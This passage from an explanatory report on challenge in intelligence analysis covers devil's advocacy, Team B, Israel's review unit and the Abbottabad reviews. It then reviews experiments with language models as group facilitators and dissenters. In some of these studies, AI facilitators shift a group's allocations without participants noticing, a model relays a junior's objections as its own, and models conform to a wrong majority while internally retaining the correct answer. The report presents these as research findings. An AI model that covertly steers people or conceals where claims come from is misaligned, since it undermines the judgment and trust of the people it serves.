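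Deference to experts has the same effect. In the weeks before Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973, the head of the US committee responsible for warnings twice wanted to issue a warning, but deferred to the CIA's Middle East specialists both times. The supervisor of the military analysts later recalled that they had decided not to panic until they saw a certain sign. When it appeared, they waited for another, and then for a third, by which time the war had begun.

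Subordinates have good reason to keep quiet about their doubts. Nextgov's *The challenge for bosses* (2013) describes an experiment in which teams of four students worked on a supply-chain problem. The team leaders often reacted badly to suggestions that their favored course might have flaws.

### Who does the challenging

The four main forms of challenge differ in who does the work, how independent they are, and what the minister or the analysts receive.

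| Form | Who does the work | Independence | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocacy | Someone assigned to argue against the judgment, whatever that person believes | Often low, if the advocate shares an office and a manager with the authors | The best available case against the judgment |
| Red team | A separate group, often reasoning as the adversary would | Depends on who appoints the group and who reads its work | The adversary's likely plan, or a list of weaknesses |
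| Competing teams | Two or more groups with access to the same data | High during the work, but whoever picks the members can shape the result | A second full estimate |
| Genuine dissent | Anyone who disagrees | Independent in belief, but often dependent on the boss for promotion | A different judgment, in a footnote, memo or meeting |

In the border case, a devil's advocate would write the strongest argument that the troops will attack. A red team would plan the attack as the other country's general staff might, and work out which preparations that country could hide. A competing team would start again from the raw reports. A genuine dissenter would be a colleague who had put the chance of an attack at 50% all along.

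### Assigned and sincere dissent in experiments

In the best-known early experiment, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) gave groups a business case and compared three ways of reaching a decision. Some groups worked toward consensus. Others used devil's advocacy, in which half the group criticized the other half's proposal. The rest used dialectical inquiry, in which half the group built a rival proposal on opposite assumptions and the two halves then debated. Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry both led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did. However, members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to accept the result, so a manager who asks staff which method they prefer will tend to choose the weakest one.

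*The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) compared each group's work with what its members produced alone. Groups that argued did significantly better than their average member, and consensus groups did not. The kind of argument a group uses matters less. A 1986 study found that dialectical inquiry brought out better assumptions than devil's advocacy, but *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* (Stone, Sivitanides and Magro) found the opposite in 25 groups working on a planning task. The groups using devil's advocacy also took longer.

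Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of the experiments found that individuals exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than those who were not, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003). That is encouraging, but a person who reads a critique alone has no colleagues to please and no published assessment to defend. In a broader review, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, Coulthart (2015) drew a random sample from more than 2,000 studies and also found moderate to strong evidence for devil's advocacy. He found the same for Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, but later, larger trials did not support that finding, so his rating of devil's advocacy deserves some caution.

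These comparisons show that an assigned critic is better than none, but not whether an assigned critic is as good as a sincere one. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth set out to test this. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes the design of one experiment. Each participant considered a compensation case and learned that two other people also favored a low sum. A third person either agreed or argued for a high sum. Some participants believed this dissenter was sincere, while others knew the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The dissenter's arguments were scripted and identical, so any difference had to come from what participants thought of the person making them. Afterward, participants listed their thoughts about the case.

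A devil's advocate seemed mainly to make people think of more support for their original view, according to *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001). The paper's own experiment tested whether it helps to know what the advocate really believes. The advocate was known to hold the assigned position in one condition and to disagree with it in another, and in a third nobody knew. A sincere minority did better than all three kinds of advocate on the number and quality of solutions people produced, so even a believer seems to lose influence by taking on the role. Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending. She adds that a majority's power lies in its unanimity, so a single sincere challenger can free others to think for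 themselves, even if the challenger is wrong.

There is also a statistical reason to listen more closely to a sincere dissenter. Suppose that 10 of 100 agreed judgments are wrong. If an advocate has to object to all 100, the chance that any given judgment is wrong stays at 10% after the objection. A colleague who objects only when convinced might object to 40% of the wrong judgments and 5% of the sound ones, which is 4 wrong judgments and between 4 and 5 sound ones. When this colleague objects, the chance of an error is therefore nearly 50%. The advocate's arguments may be just as good, but listeners have to weigh them without that evidence.

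*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) tested people closer to real decision-makers, placing 201 employees and managers from companies and public bodies in groups of three. In some groups all three members had privately favored the same option, while in others they had disagreed. Some groups of each kind used devil's advocacy. The experiment measured how much each group sought information that supported its preferred option. Real disagreement prevented a one-sided search more effectively than devil's advocacy did. Differences in confidence explained much of this effect, presumably because a group that feels less sure of its answer has more reason to look for contrary facts. The experiment did not measure whether the groups reached the right answer.

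This makes the border team's independent estimates, written before the meeting, more useful because they show the manager whether anyone already disagrees. If someone does, the manager should ask that person to make the case, and assign a devil's advocate only if nobody disagrees.

Disagreement can do harm that a one-hour experiment with strangers won't reveal. *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes*, a meta-analysis of 78 articles about top managers, found that organizations tended to do worse when those managers disagreed over strategy. Rice Business explains that managers who feel they have had a fight close their minds to the other side and share less information afterward. Some of the link may run the other way, since managers of a firm in trouble have more to disagree about. The finding may also apply less to analysts, who can settle some arguments over a satellite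 image by looking again, than to directors who want the same budget. Still, an agency can't assume that more conflict is always better.

### Team B and the choice of challengers

The most famous competing team in US intelligence arose after official estimates in the 1960s repeatedly put the future Soviet missile force too low. The 1964 estimate was 400 to 700 intercontinental missile launchers by mid-1970, but the true number was 1,371, according to the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a history by the former official Raymond Garthoff. By 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, thought the estimates were still too complacent. It proposed that outsiders examine the same secret data and write a rival assessment. One director of central intelligence resisted, but his successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976.

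Three outside panels did the work. Two dealt with the technical questions of missile accuracy and air defenses, and the third with Soviet objectives. People usually mean the third panel, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, when they refer to "Team B". The U.S. Department of State's *Intelligence Report of Team B* (1976) describes its task as determining whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the official estimate held. The panel was therefore asked to argue for one conclusion, although the exercise was called competitive analysis. CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) lists two generals and the future deputy defense secretary Paul Wolfowitz among the attendees.

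The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) approved of the idea but criticized its execution. On the technical questions, the two sides exchanged arguments and the outsiders made a useful contribution. On objectives, the committee thought the choice of panel members had "predetermined" the outcome. The panel also spent much of its effort attacking old estimates when it was supposed to write alternatives to the current one. The agencies made matters worse by sending fairly junior specialists to debate well-known, articulate opponents. Someone also leaked a one-sided version to the press.

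The senators disagreed about what this meant. Gary Hart called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker. Daniel Patrick Moynihan answered that anyone asking why past estimates were too low should ask people who thought so at the time. Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee had declined to say which side was right, and argued that nobody can judge an estimate's quality without considering its accuracy.

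Wallop's objection was fair, but evidence that emerged later contradicted the team he was defending. Garthoff judged that virtually all of the objectives panel's criticisms turned out to be wrong. The panel expected the Soviet Union to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but the actual number was 235. It described a relentless military buildup when Soviet leaders had just slowed their military spending. When it found no sign of a new Soviet method for detecting submarines, it treated the lack of evidence as ominous, much as analysts later did with Iraq. Garthoff also concluded that the exercise had little direct effect on later estimates, though it encouraged the more pessimistic military services and made some CIA statements more equivocal.

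Moynihan was partly right, because challengers who agree with the estimate would be useless. But by 1973 the official estimators had already judged that the Soviets would seek at least parity, and a margin of superiority if they could get it, so the panel was correcting an error that the estimators had largely noticed. A second panel of people who thought the estimates too alarming would have shown Bush how much of the disagreement came from the evidence and how much from the choice of people. The committee similarly recommended outside panels with a broad range of views, under closer supervision. By 1978 Moynihan could report that the team's views had gone "from heresy to respectability", but influence is a poor test of the exercise's success.

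### Israel's review unit before October 7

Israel gave the job of challenging its analysts to a permanent department. After the surprise attack of 1973, a commission led by the judge Shimon Agranat blamed the intelligence failure largely on the dominance of military intelligence, and called for more than one service to produce assessments. Military intelligence created the department in 1974 to check and contradict the work of its other branches, Al Majalla reports. The department's nickname, *Ipcha Mistabra*, is Aramaic for roughly "the opposite turned out to be true."

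On October 7, 2023, Hamas fighters from Gaza invaded southern Israel and killed about 1,200 people. Most Israeli leaders had believed that Hamas was deterred and wanted quiet, but the head of the review unit disagreed. According to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, he sent notes on September 21 and 26 to decision-makers throughout the military and government, arguing that Hamas would soon start a confrontation. His reasons were strategic: Israel was moving toward normal relations with Saudi Arabia, and the rival Palestinian Authority showed signs of recovery. He made the same case at an annual assessment session on September 26 and in front of the head of military intelligence the next day.

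The prevailing assessment did not change. This account is the officer's own, from a letter he wrote in December 2023 that an Israeli broadcaster obtained. The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures* also mentions two assessments that September and says the unit had shrunk to a handful of staff. Bar (2024), in *7 October*, notes that the rank of the unit's commander had fallen too, and thinks the unit had lost its relevance by then. In an army, readers judge how seriously to take a warning by the rank of the person who signs it.

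Lower-ranking people had also dissented, with more concrete evidence. Lawfare describes a young noncommissioned officer who wrote three warnings over six months about Hamas exercises that simulated raids on Israeli communities. Shortly before the attack, a sergeant in the signals intelligence unit, who may be the same person, wrote to senior officers that the plan no longer existed only on paper. The Institute for Defense Analyses quotes a lieutenant colonel's answer to the sergeant's warnings: "It sounds imaginary to me." The unit's head had a theory of why Hamas would attack soon and the sergeant had evidence of how, so together they would have made a much stronger case than either did alone.

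The army published part of its internal review in February 2025, and the domestic security service, Shin Bet, followed in March. *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?* (Roll, 2025) summarizes the army's findings that officers misread the signs because they believed Hamas was deterred, and that nobody used the contrary information to question this belief. The Jerusalem Post reported that the reviews also found Hamas had come close to a mass invasion three times between April 2022 and April 2023. Israeli intelligence learned of this only during the war, from captured documents and prisoners. By June 2025, the government had not appointed a state commission, which might have asked why the unit's notes had so little effect.

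The unit's warnings probably failed partly for reasons outside intelligence. Roll argues that much of the mistaken belief about Hamas originated with political leaders, who had built a regional strategy on it. *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024) goes further, arguing that leaders' worldviews and priorities determine whether they challenge, discount or ignore the warnings they receive. The unit's notes did reach these leaders, so wider distribution alone would not have helped. Nobody who received a note had to answer it. Judging the unit fairly would also require knowing its earlier record, because its readers had some reason to discount its warnings if it had predicted a confrontation every autumn.

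### The reviews of Abbottabad

President Obama had to decide what to do about the disagreement over Osama bin Laden. Time's *How It Went Down* reports that by December 2010, a CIA team was 60% confident that the al-Qaeda leader was living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Obama told the CIA to make certain without alerting bin Laden, but most ways of becoming more certain also raised the risk that he would notice and flee. The reviewers therefore had limited time and had to work mainly with the evidence they had.

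*Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2013) reports that about 40 intelligence reviews considered whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The evidence also fitted another terrorist, a drug dealer or a rich recluse. At a meeting in March 2011, the leader of the CIA team put the chance that it was bin Laden at up to 95%, and a senior CIA official said 60%. Most people were near 80%, but some were as low as 30% or 40%. Michael Leiter, who headed the National Counterterrorism Center and was outside the CIA team, put it at about 40%, according to the journalist Bob Woodward, cited in emptywheel's *WH Stenographer* (2011). Obama complained that he was getting "not more certainty but more confusion", and settled on fifty-fifty. He ordered the raid, and bin Laden was in the compound.

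A single outcome doesn't show that the doubters reasoned badly. Their doubts had an effect, since the president acted on a lower probability than the CIA team's leader had given him. He could therefore plan for an empty house, which he might have neglected if he had heard only "95%". But the process lacked an explanation of why people who had seen much the same evidence were 60 percentage points apart. A decision-maker who hears only "40%" has nothing to check unless the analyst adds a reason, such as "I think the courier has another employer".

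### When a challenge has an effect

Three famous cases are weak evidence for general rules, especially since a challenge that quietly prevents a failure rarely becomes famous. But the cases agree with the experiments on several points. Challenge worked best on questions that evidence could settle, such as missile accuracy, and worst on questions about intentions, where each side could interpret the same fact differently. It had more effect when someone had to respond. Obama had to approve or refuse a raid, whereas the recipients of the Israeli notes could file them without acting on them. Challenge was less effective whenever people could dismiss it, either because the challengers all came from one side of the debate, as in 1976, or because objecting was their job.

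A manager in the border case could meet these conditions by giving the colleague who estimated 50% two days and full access to the file. The colleague would write one page naming the reports that the draft's author had misread. The author would have to answer in writing before publication, and someone outside their chain of command would decide whether the disagreement goes to the minister. Both would also write down in advance which new observation would change their minds. The analysts of 1973 kept waiting for one more sign; had they done this, they could have compared each new sign with what they had written. Davis suggested that managers first ask analysts what would change their minds, and then have the team review all the evidence again as if the key assumption were different.

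Even a well-run challenge will usually leave the judgment unchanged. Davis expected this but still wanted the procedure as insurance. He compared experts' settled views to nuclear power plants, which are very productive between meltdowns. Suppose again that 10 of 100 agreed judgments are wrong, and that challenges catch two of them. The other 98 judgments stand, and a skeptical budget office will conclude that the procedure fails 98% of the time. But if one of the two errors it caught concerned a war, the procedure has probably been worth many times its cost.

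The calculation also has to include false alarms. If challengers talk the service out of three of the 90 sound judgments, it has corrected two errors and made three new ones. That is worth it only if the average corrected error would have done more than one and a half times as much harm as the average new one. A missed attack usually does far more harm than a needless alert, but a needless alert can frighten a neighbor into mobilizing. This is a reason to challenge only the judgments where an error would do the most harm, and to let a challenge lower the stated confidence in a conclusion without always reversing it.

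If the choice is left to analysts, they may not use structured techniques at all. In Coulthart's survey of 80 analysts at one US agency, one in three said they never used them, and nobody used the available ones on the Iraq estimate. It is safer to require a challenge for certain kinds of judgment, such as any forecast that a neighbor will not attack, and then to check whether the challenges help. Counting how often a challenge led to a new request to the collectors, an added caveat or a different probability is a better measure of this than counting overturned judgments. If a year of challenges has produced none of these changes, the exercise has become a formality, and the agency should change the people involved, the questions or the obligation to reply before it gives up on the practice.

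## Using an AI system as the dissenter in a group

An agency could assign an AI system to argue against the group's view, since it costs little, can join every meeting and has no career to protect. People may discount its objections, as they tend to do with anyone whose job is to object. But groups also often go wrong when everyone is free to speak, because nobody mentions the fact that would have changed their minds, and an AI system might help with that too.

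### The hidden-profile task

Suppose three analysts meet to discuss the border. All of them know that the government announced maneuvers and has not called up its reservists, so they lean toward believing that the activity is an exercise. Only the imagery analyst has seen the blood supplies, only the economist knows that the central bank is moving its reserves out of foreign banks, and only the leadership analyst has heard that the president canceled a trip abroad. Each fact seems minor to the person who holds it, but together the three facts point to an attack.

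Psychologists study this situation with the hidden-profile task, which Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985. Researchers divide facts about several options among a group's members so that they can find the right answer only if they share the facts that each of them alone has. Most groups choose wrongly, though they do much better when every member starts with all the facts.

Probability partly explains why groups discuss facts that everyone knows more often than facts that only one member knows. If each of three analysts has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all three know has a 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66% chance of coming up, while a fact that only one knows has a 30% chance. People also prefer to mention facts that support their first choice, and they discount facts that count against it. A facilitator who gets everyone to share therefore solves only part of the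 problem.

### Two trials with different results

In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three strangers to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. Each candidate had ten ratings. All three members saw four of them, and each member also saw two that the others did not. The best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, which was four, compared with three for each of the others. Each member's own information favored a different candidate.

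In two thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the text chat as a facilitator. As new messages arrived, it scored from 0 to 100 how useful it would be to summarize the discussion, prompt a quiet member, or argue for someone other than the favorite. If the highest score exceeded 70, it wrote a short message. In 46 groups everyone saw its messages, and in another 46 each member had a private facilitator. The model did not know the ratings. All three members voted for the best candidate in 32.6% of groups without a facilitator, and in 56.5% of groups with either a public or a private one.

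Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, found no such gain when 281 groups of five chose a host city for a sporting event. Groups with GPT-4o as facilitator mentioned about three more of the 30 available facts than groups without help. Every member contributed a new fact in 61% of the GPT-4o groups, compared with 39% of the groups without help. But the GPT-4o groups chose the best city 23% of the time, compared with 31% for the groups without help. That drop could be due to chance, but with 70 groups of each kind, a true gain of more than about 6 percentage points is unlikely. Human facilitators made no significant difference either.

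| | Córdova and colleagues | Alsobay and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Members' starting information | Favored three different candidates, one of them the best | Favored the same wrong city for all five |
| How to tell which option is best | Count the "exceptional" ratings | Weigh points for and against |
| When the model posted | When a message seemed useful enough | Every 90 seconds, and when addressed |
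| Did it argue the other side? | Yes | No |
| What counted as right | A unanimous vote for the best candidate | A majority reporting the best city as the group's choice |

The starting positions probably matter most. In the hiring trial, the member who leaned toward the best candidate did not face a majority for anyone else. In the city trial, everyone began with the same wrong favorite and kept giving it too much weight. If the groups with GPT-4o had added up the points for and against that they mentioned, 63% would have chosen the best city. Facts about the favorite were nearly twice as strongly linked to the final choice as facts about the best city.

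The hiring task was also easier for a facilitator to help with. GPT-5's instructions required it to list each candidate's "exceptional" ratings in its summaries, and the number of these ratings determined the right answer. The newer model, the timing or the counterarguments may have helped too, but the trials differed in all of these. Message length probably doesn't explain the difference, since GPT-5 was limited to 75 words and GPT-4o averaged 79.

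Intelligence teams are usually like the groups choosing a city. In 2002 nearly all the analysts shared the same wrong presumption about Iraq, and analysts have no rule for how many points to give a piece of evidence such as a blood supply. The disappointing trial is therefore the better guide to what an agency should expect.

### More agreement, not always better judgment

In the hiring trial, a group counted as right only if it voted unanimously, so anything that made members agree could raise the score. Groups with a facilitator sent nearly 60% more messages expressing agreement with a choice. Córdova and colleagues' odds ratios imply that 23 of the 46 groups without a facilitator voted unanimously, compared with 37 of those with private messages and 38 of those with public ones. Among the unanimous groups, 65% of those without a facilitator were right, compared with 70% of those with private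 messages and 68% of those with public ones.

So the facilitator mainly produced more unanimous votes, which were about as likely to be right as before. With either type of message, 11 more groups agreed on the best candidate and three or four more agreed on a wrong one. In 25 of the 52 facilitated groups that chose correctly, at most one member had seen enough ratings to identify the best candidate. The other members seem to have gone along or guessed.

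That trade-off is good for a hiring committee, which has to choose someone, but it may leave a minister worse off, because disagreement within a team is a useful warning.

An AI facilitator can also steer a group without recommending anything. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 879 people, in groups of three, divided real money among charities. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but they shifted some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants preferred facilitated discussions, mainly because they felt more inclusive, yet the transcripts showed that participation was no more equal. The evidence for the shift comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs confirming. Still, an agency should compare its teams' conclusions with and without a facilitator, because satisfied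 users may not have noticed any steering.

### Models as devil's advocates

An early experiment used a language model to argue against another AI system. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) asked 120 small groups to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each group was given a prediction program's answer. The researchers had deliberately left Black defendants with few prior crimes out of the program's training data, and in the test the program was right about only 37.5% of such defendants, compared with 62.5% of the others.

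GPT-3.5 then argued against either the program's prediction or the group's majority. In some groups it posted three criticisms at the start, and in others it replied when a member defended the position it was opposing. Only the version that replied to members and opposed the program made groups significantly more accurate. This is weak evidence, because the result barely passed the usual statistical threshold and this was one of four versions tested. Accuracy also improved mainly for defendants like those in the program's training data, not for those whose outcomes it predicted least accurately.

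Members of the most accurate groups rated their own performance and teamwork lowest, so user ratings were a poor guide to accuracy, as with human devil's advocates. The experiment also suggests that a second model should challenge the AI adviser's draft as well as the analysts' opinions.

Differences in rank make dissent harder. For *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) formed 24 groups in South Korea, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". Their instructions led seniors and juniors to prefer different options, and the seniors would decide whether the junior received a bonus. Each group held one discussion without AI and one with GPT-4o, which posted a message after every eight turns. In some groups, it posted only its own counterarguments. In others, the junior could also send it objections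 privately, which it reworded and posted as its own without the seniors knowing.

Juniors were more satisfied when the model raised only its own counterarguments. When it also relayed theirs, they felt less safe disagreeing, rating their safety at 3.2 out of 7, compared with 4.3 without AI. They watched seniors dismiss their ideas because the seniors thought the ideas came from the AI. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior said. About 80% of decisions matched what the seniors preferred. The tasks had no right answer, so the experiment cannot show whether either version improves judgment. Only about a dozen juniors tried each version.

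Relaying objections this way also hides that a colleague believes them, which is a large part of why sincere dissent is worth hearing. If analysts fear retaliation, an ombuds outside their chain of command is probably a better channel than a disguised message.

### Groups made of models

An agency could also have several models debate a question before an analyst reads the result. In the usual procedure, called multi-agent debate, each model first answers alone. A program then shows each model the others' answers and reasons and prompts it to revise its own. After a few rounds, the program takes the majority answer or has another model choose. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) credits Du and colleagues with introducing the method and showing that it improved accuracy. It also cites a later finding by Choi and colleagues that debate was no more accurate than separate answers combined in the same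 way. Much of the benefit seems to come from having several answers rather than from the discussion.

Discussion can even do harm, because models sometimes conform to a group's wrong answer. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 open models a wrong answer on which seven other participants agreed. On average, the models switched from their own answer to the group's 13.3% of the time. Asking them to reason step by step halved that rate to 6.7%.

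In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, people followed a wrong majority about 32% of the time, but only 5.5% of the time if one other person gave the correct answer. The models did not benefit from an ally in the same way. When the majority shared a group label with the model, such as "Group Blue", conformity was 16.7%. Adding a correct dissenter from Group Blue barely changed that rate, and adding one from "Group Green" raised it to 21.4%. A program that runs a debate between models should therefore remove their names and labels, and its operators shouldn't rely on one sound model to correct the others.

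*From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) reports that groups of models benefited when a member followed the majority to an answer better than its own. But a single switch to a worse answer could turn a group's gain from discussion into a loss.

A model that gives in to a group may still carry traces of its original reasoning. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked four open models questions such as what the capital is of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. After a model answered correctly, three scripted participants all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome. The models switched to the wrong answer between 8% and 90% of the time, depending on the model. Ni and Zou decoded the models' internal activity as they gave the wrong answer. In three of the four, the unstated country behind the correct answer, here Spain, still appeared more often than an unrelated country. The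 signal was strong in only one of them, and it shows that the information was present, not that the model believed it. Agreement at the end of a debate can therefore overstate how far the models' reasoning has converged.

Qwen3.5-4B, one of the four models, gave in 89% of the time when its own first answer was hidden, compared with 8% when it was visible. Anchoring makes a model slow to accept new evidence, but here it also seems to keep the model from giving in. A program can avoid this trade-off by storing every model's first answer before the debate and using the debate to collect arguments rather than votes.

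Models that stand in for particular people also agree too much. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) replayed 100 human group discussions of a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. A copy of DeepSeek V4 Flash replaced each person and started from that person's answer. Among the 45 groups in which everyone had spoken, 51% of the human groups reached full agreement, compared with 85% of the model groups and 96% when the models used their reasoning mode.

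Shao then replaced the puzzle's letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern". In reasoning mode, 99% of the model groups still agreed fully, but 74% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer. Conformity was only part of the cause, because on the original puzzle 91% of the groups in reasoning mode agreed even when the models could not see one another's messages. An agency that uses models to rehearse a cabinet meeting should expect them to agree much more than the people in the real meeting will.

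The proportion of AI members can also affect how a group reaches agreement. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), participants repeatedly described an abstract shape to random partners. Groups in which one member in eight was an AI agreed on a description slightly better than all-human groups. Groups in which a third or half of the members were AI agreed less well. When three quarters were AI, groups agreed well again, but on the AI members' way of describing the shape. People at first resisted wording they thought came from an AI, then adopted it as it became the norm. Describing shapes is very different from judging a government's intentions, but the result is a reason to give a team of analysts one AI participant rather than several copies of the same model.

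Most of these experiments used open models on puzzles and factual questions, so the models an agency buys may resist pressure better. The agency can test this by showing its own model a majority that agrees on a wrong answer and counting how often the model switches to that answer.

### Designing the objection

Public messages are the better default. In the hiring trial, groups chose correctly as often with public messages as with private ones, and participants rated the public facilitator higher on nearly every question. Only the groups with public messages shared significantly more of the hidden ratings for the best candidate than groups without help. Public messages also leave a single record that everyone can check. Some participants in the city trial disliked being singled out in front of the group, so a private message is useful for reminding an analyst of a report that only they have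 read. If colleagues are not cleared to see the report, neither kind of message helps, and the manager has to get them cleared or find a reviewer who can see everything.

The model should object in response to what happens in the discussion rather than at fixed intervals. Participants in the city trial found GPT-4o more distracting than a human facilitator, and some felt rushed. Lee and colleagues suggest intervening when a group converges quickly, repeats its agreement without new evidence or is about to decide. A program could also check whether the team has discussed every report in its table of evidence. If the analysts settle on the explanation that they are seeing an exercise and nobody has mentioned the blood supplies, the program would prompt them to discuss the supplies before the vote. None of these trials compared fixed with triggered messages, so this advice rests more on participants'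 complaints than on measured results.

The agency also has to decide whether the model should argue its own view or an assigned one. In practice, a model holds a view if it keeps giving the same answer in fresh sessions without being told which side to take. Chiang and colleagues hoped models would offer "genuine opposing viewpoints", but GPT-3.5 opposed whatever position its instructions named. Seniors in the South Korean groups noticed that the AI's stance shifted with the group's, which made it less credible.

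An estimate made before the model is given the team's draft is a better basis for an objection. If that estimate differs widely from the team's, the model argues for it. Otherwise, the model can argue an assigned case, labeled as such. An objection based on the model's own estimate is evidence of a possible error, like a sincere colleague's dissent. An agency can measure the strength of that evidence by running the model on old cases and counting how often judgments that differed widely from the model's estimates were wrong. It can then show that share beside each objection. Nobody seems to have tested whether analysts take an objection more seriously when it is based on the model's own estimate than when it is assigned.

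The model's messages should be few and short so that people don't start ignoring them. GPT-4o averaged 79 words, while the human facilitators in the same trial averaged 9. The team should also have to respond. Lee and colleagues propose that each member give a brief reply or a quick rating before the vote. In the border case, one analyst could write a sentence explaining why the blood supplies do not change the judgment, and the objection and the reply would both go into the file.

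Finally, the agency should not count agreement as success. The facilitator should not ask whether the team is ready to agree. The manager should compare the analysts' final probabilities with the ones they wrote down before the meeting. If the estimates have moved closer together but nobody can name a fact or argument that explains the change, the manager should give more weight to the earlier estimates.

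## Combining judgments and stating the probability

After the challenge, the five analysts in the border case write down their final estimates of the chance of an attack within 60 days: 10%, 20%, 27.5%, 35% and 45%. The analyst who wrote the draft has stayed at 27.5%, the result of weighing the three reports, and the colleague who began at 50% has come down to 45%. The minister wants one answer, so someone has to combine the five estimates, decide whether to adjust the result, and put it into words that the minister will understand as the analysts meant them.

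### Why averaging helps and what limits it

The five estimates average 27.5%. Under the Brier score, the average of several estimates always does at least as well as the typical estimate in the group:

score of the average = average of the scores − variance of the estimates

The variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their mean, here 0.0145. If no attack comes, the analysts' individual scores average 0.090 and the combined estimate scores 0.076. If the attack comes, the figures are 0.540 and 0.526. The gain is the same either way, and it would be zero if everyone had given the same number. The combined estimate won't beat the best analyst (the one who said 10% scores 0.01 if no attack comes), but nobody knows beforehand who that will be.

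Averaging works because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose each analyst typically misses the best estimate the evidence allows by 15 percentage points, and is as likely to be too high as too low. If the errors are independent, the average of five estimates typically misses by 15 ÷ √5 = 6.7 points. If the analysts tend to err together, the formula is

typical error of the average = 15 × √(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

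where *n* is the number of analysts and *r* is the correlation between their errors, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). With a correlation of 0.5, five analysts still miss by 11.6 points. A hundred analysts would miss by 10.7, so hiring 95 more people would gain the minister less than one point.

Averaging analysts' estimates reduces random noise, the scatter between the judgments of equally competent people. It does not remove the errors analysts share when they read the same reports, start from the same past assessment or talk before they estimate. In 2002, averaging a thousand analysts' estimates would have left the presumption about Iraq's weapons intact. Tradecraft has mostly overlooked noise, and *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* criticizes the intelligence services for putting heavy emphasis on biases while giving noise almost no attention.

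The team should also choose a method for combining the estimates before seeing them, so that a manager can't pick the method that gives the answer they want. If the analyst at 45% had written 95%, the mean would have risen to 37.5% while the median stayed at 27.5%.

### How accurate human forecasters are

Intelligence services rarely measure the accuracy of their forecasts, partly because analysts rarely state probabilities as numbers. One exception is a unit that Yirka (2014), in *Researchers measure accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, identifies as Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat. Its Middle East and Africa analysts attached numerical probabilities to most of their forecasts. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, collected 1,514 of these from about six years of reports and had experts establish what happened. Barnes had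 worked at the Secretariat.

The analysts' forecasts were accurate. In 94% of cases, they gave a probability above 50% to an event that happened or below 50% to one that didn't. Their average Brier score was 0.074, compared with 0.240 for someone who always stated the overall frequency of the events. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. The forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, while the best forecasters in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's earlier study of political experts explained about 20%. Some of the Canadians' questions were probably easier, though, so the comparison may overstate their skill. One published example gives a 10% chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months, which would be easy to get right in most years.

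The result does not depend much on which forecasts the researchers left out. About a fifth of the numerical forecasts were worded too loosely to tell clearly whether they had come true, and another group used words like "could" or "might" without a number. Counting the first group as partly right or undecided raised the score to 0.090, and counting the second as fifty-fifty forecasts raised it to 0.097.

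The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, such as saying 75% when the evidence supports 90%. Events they thought likely happened more often than their forecasts implied, and events they thought unlikely happened less often. They were most underconfident on hard questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, found the same pattern in 2,013 further forecasts that used words such as "likely", which they converted into numbers. *Correcting Judgment Correctives* suggests that training may make this worse, because it warns analysts about overconfidence and hardly mentions underconfidence.

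This record comes from one country, but the US forecasting tournament also revealed skill. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* covers two years in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events. Some forecasters were consistently better than others, which luck would not explain. Cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness predicted accuracy. Teams that shared information did about 10% better than people working alone, according to Pharmacy Times' *Teams better than individuals at intelligence analysis, research finds*. Because skill lasts, an agency with enough scored forecasts can reasonably give its better forecasters more weight.

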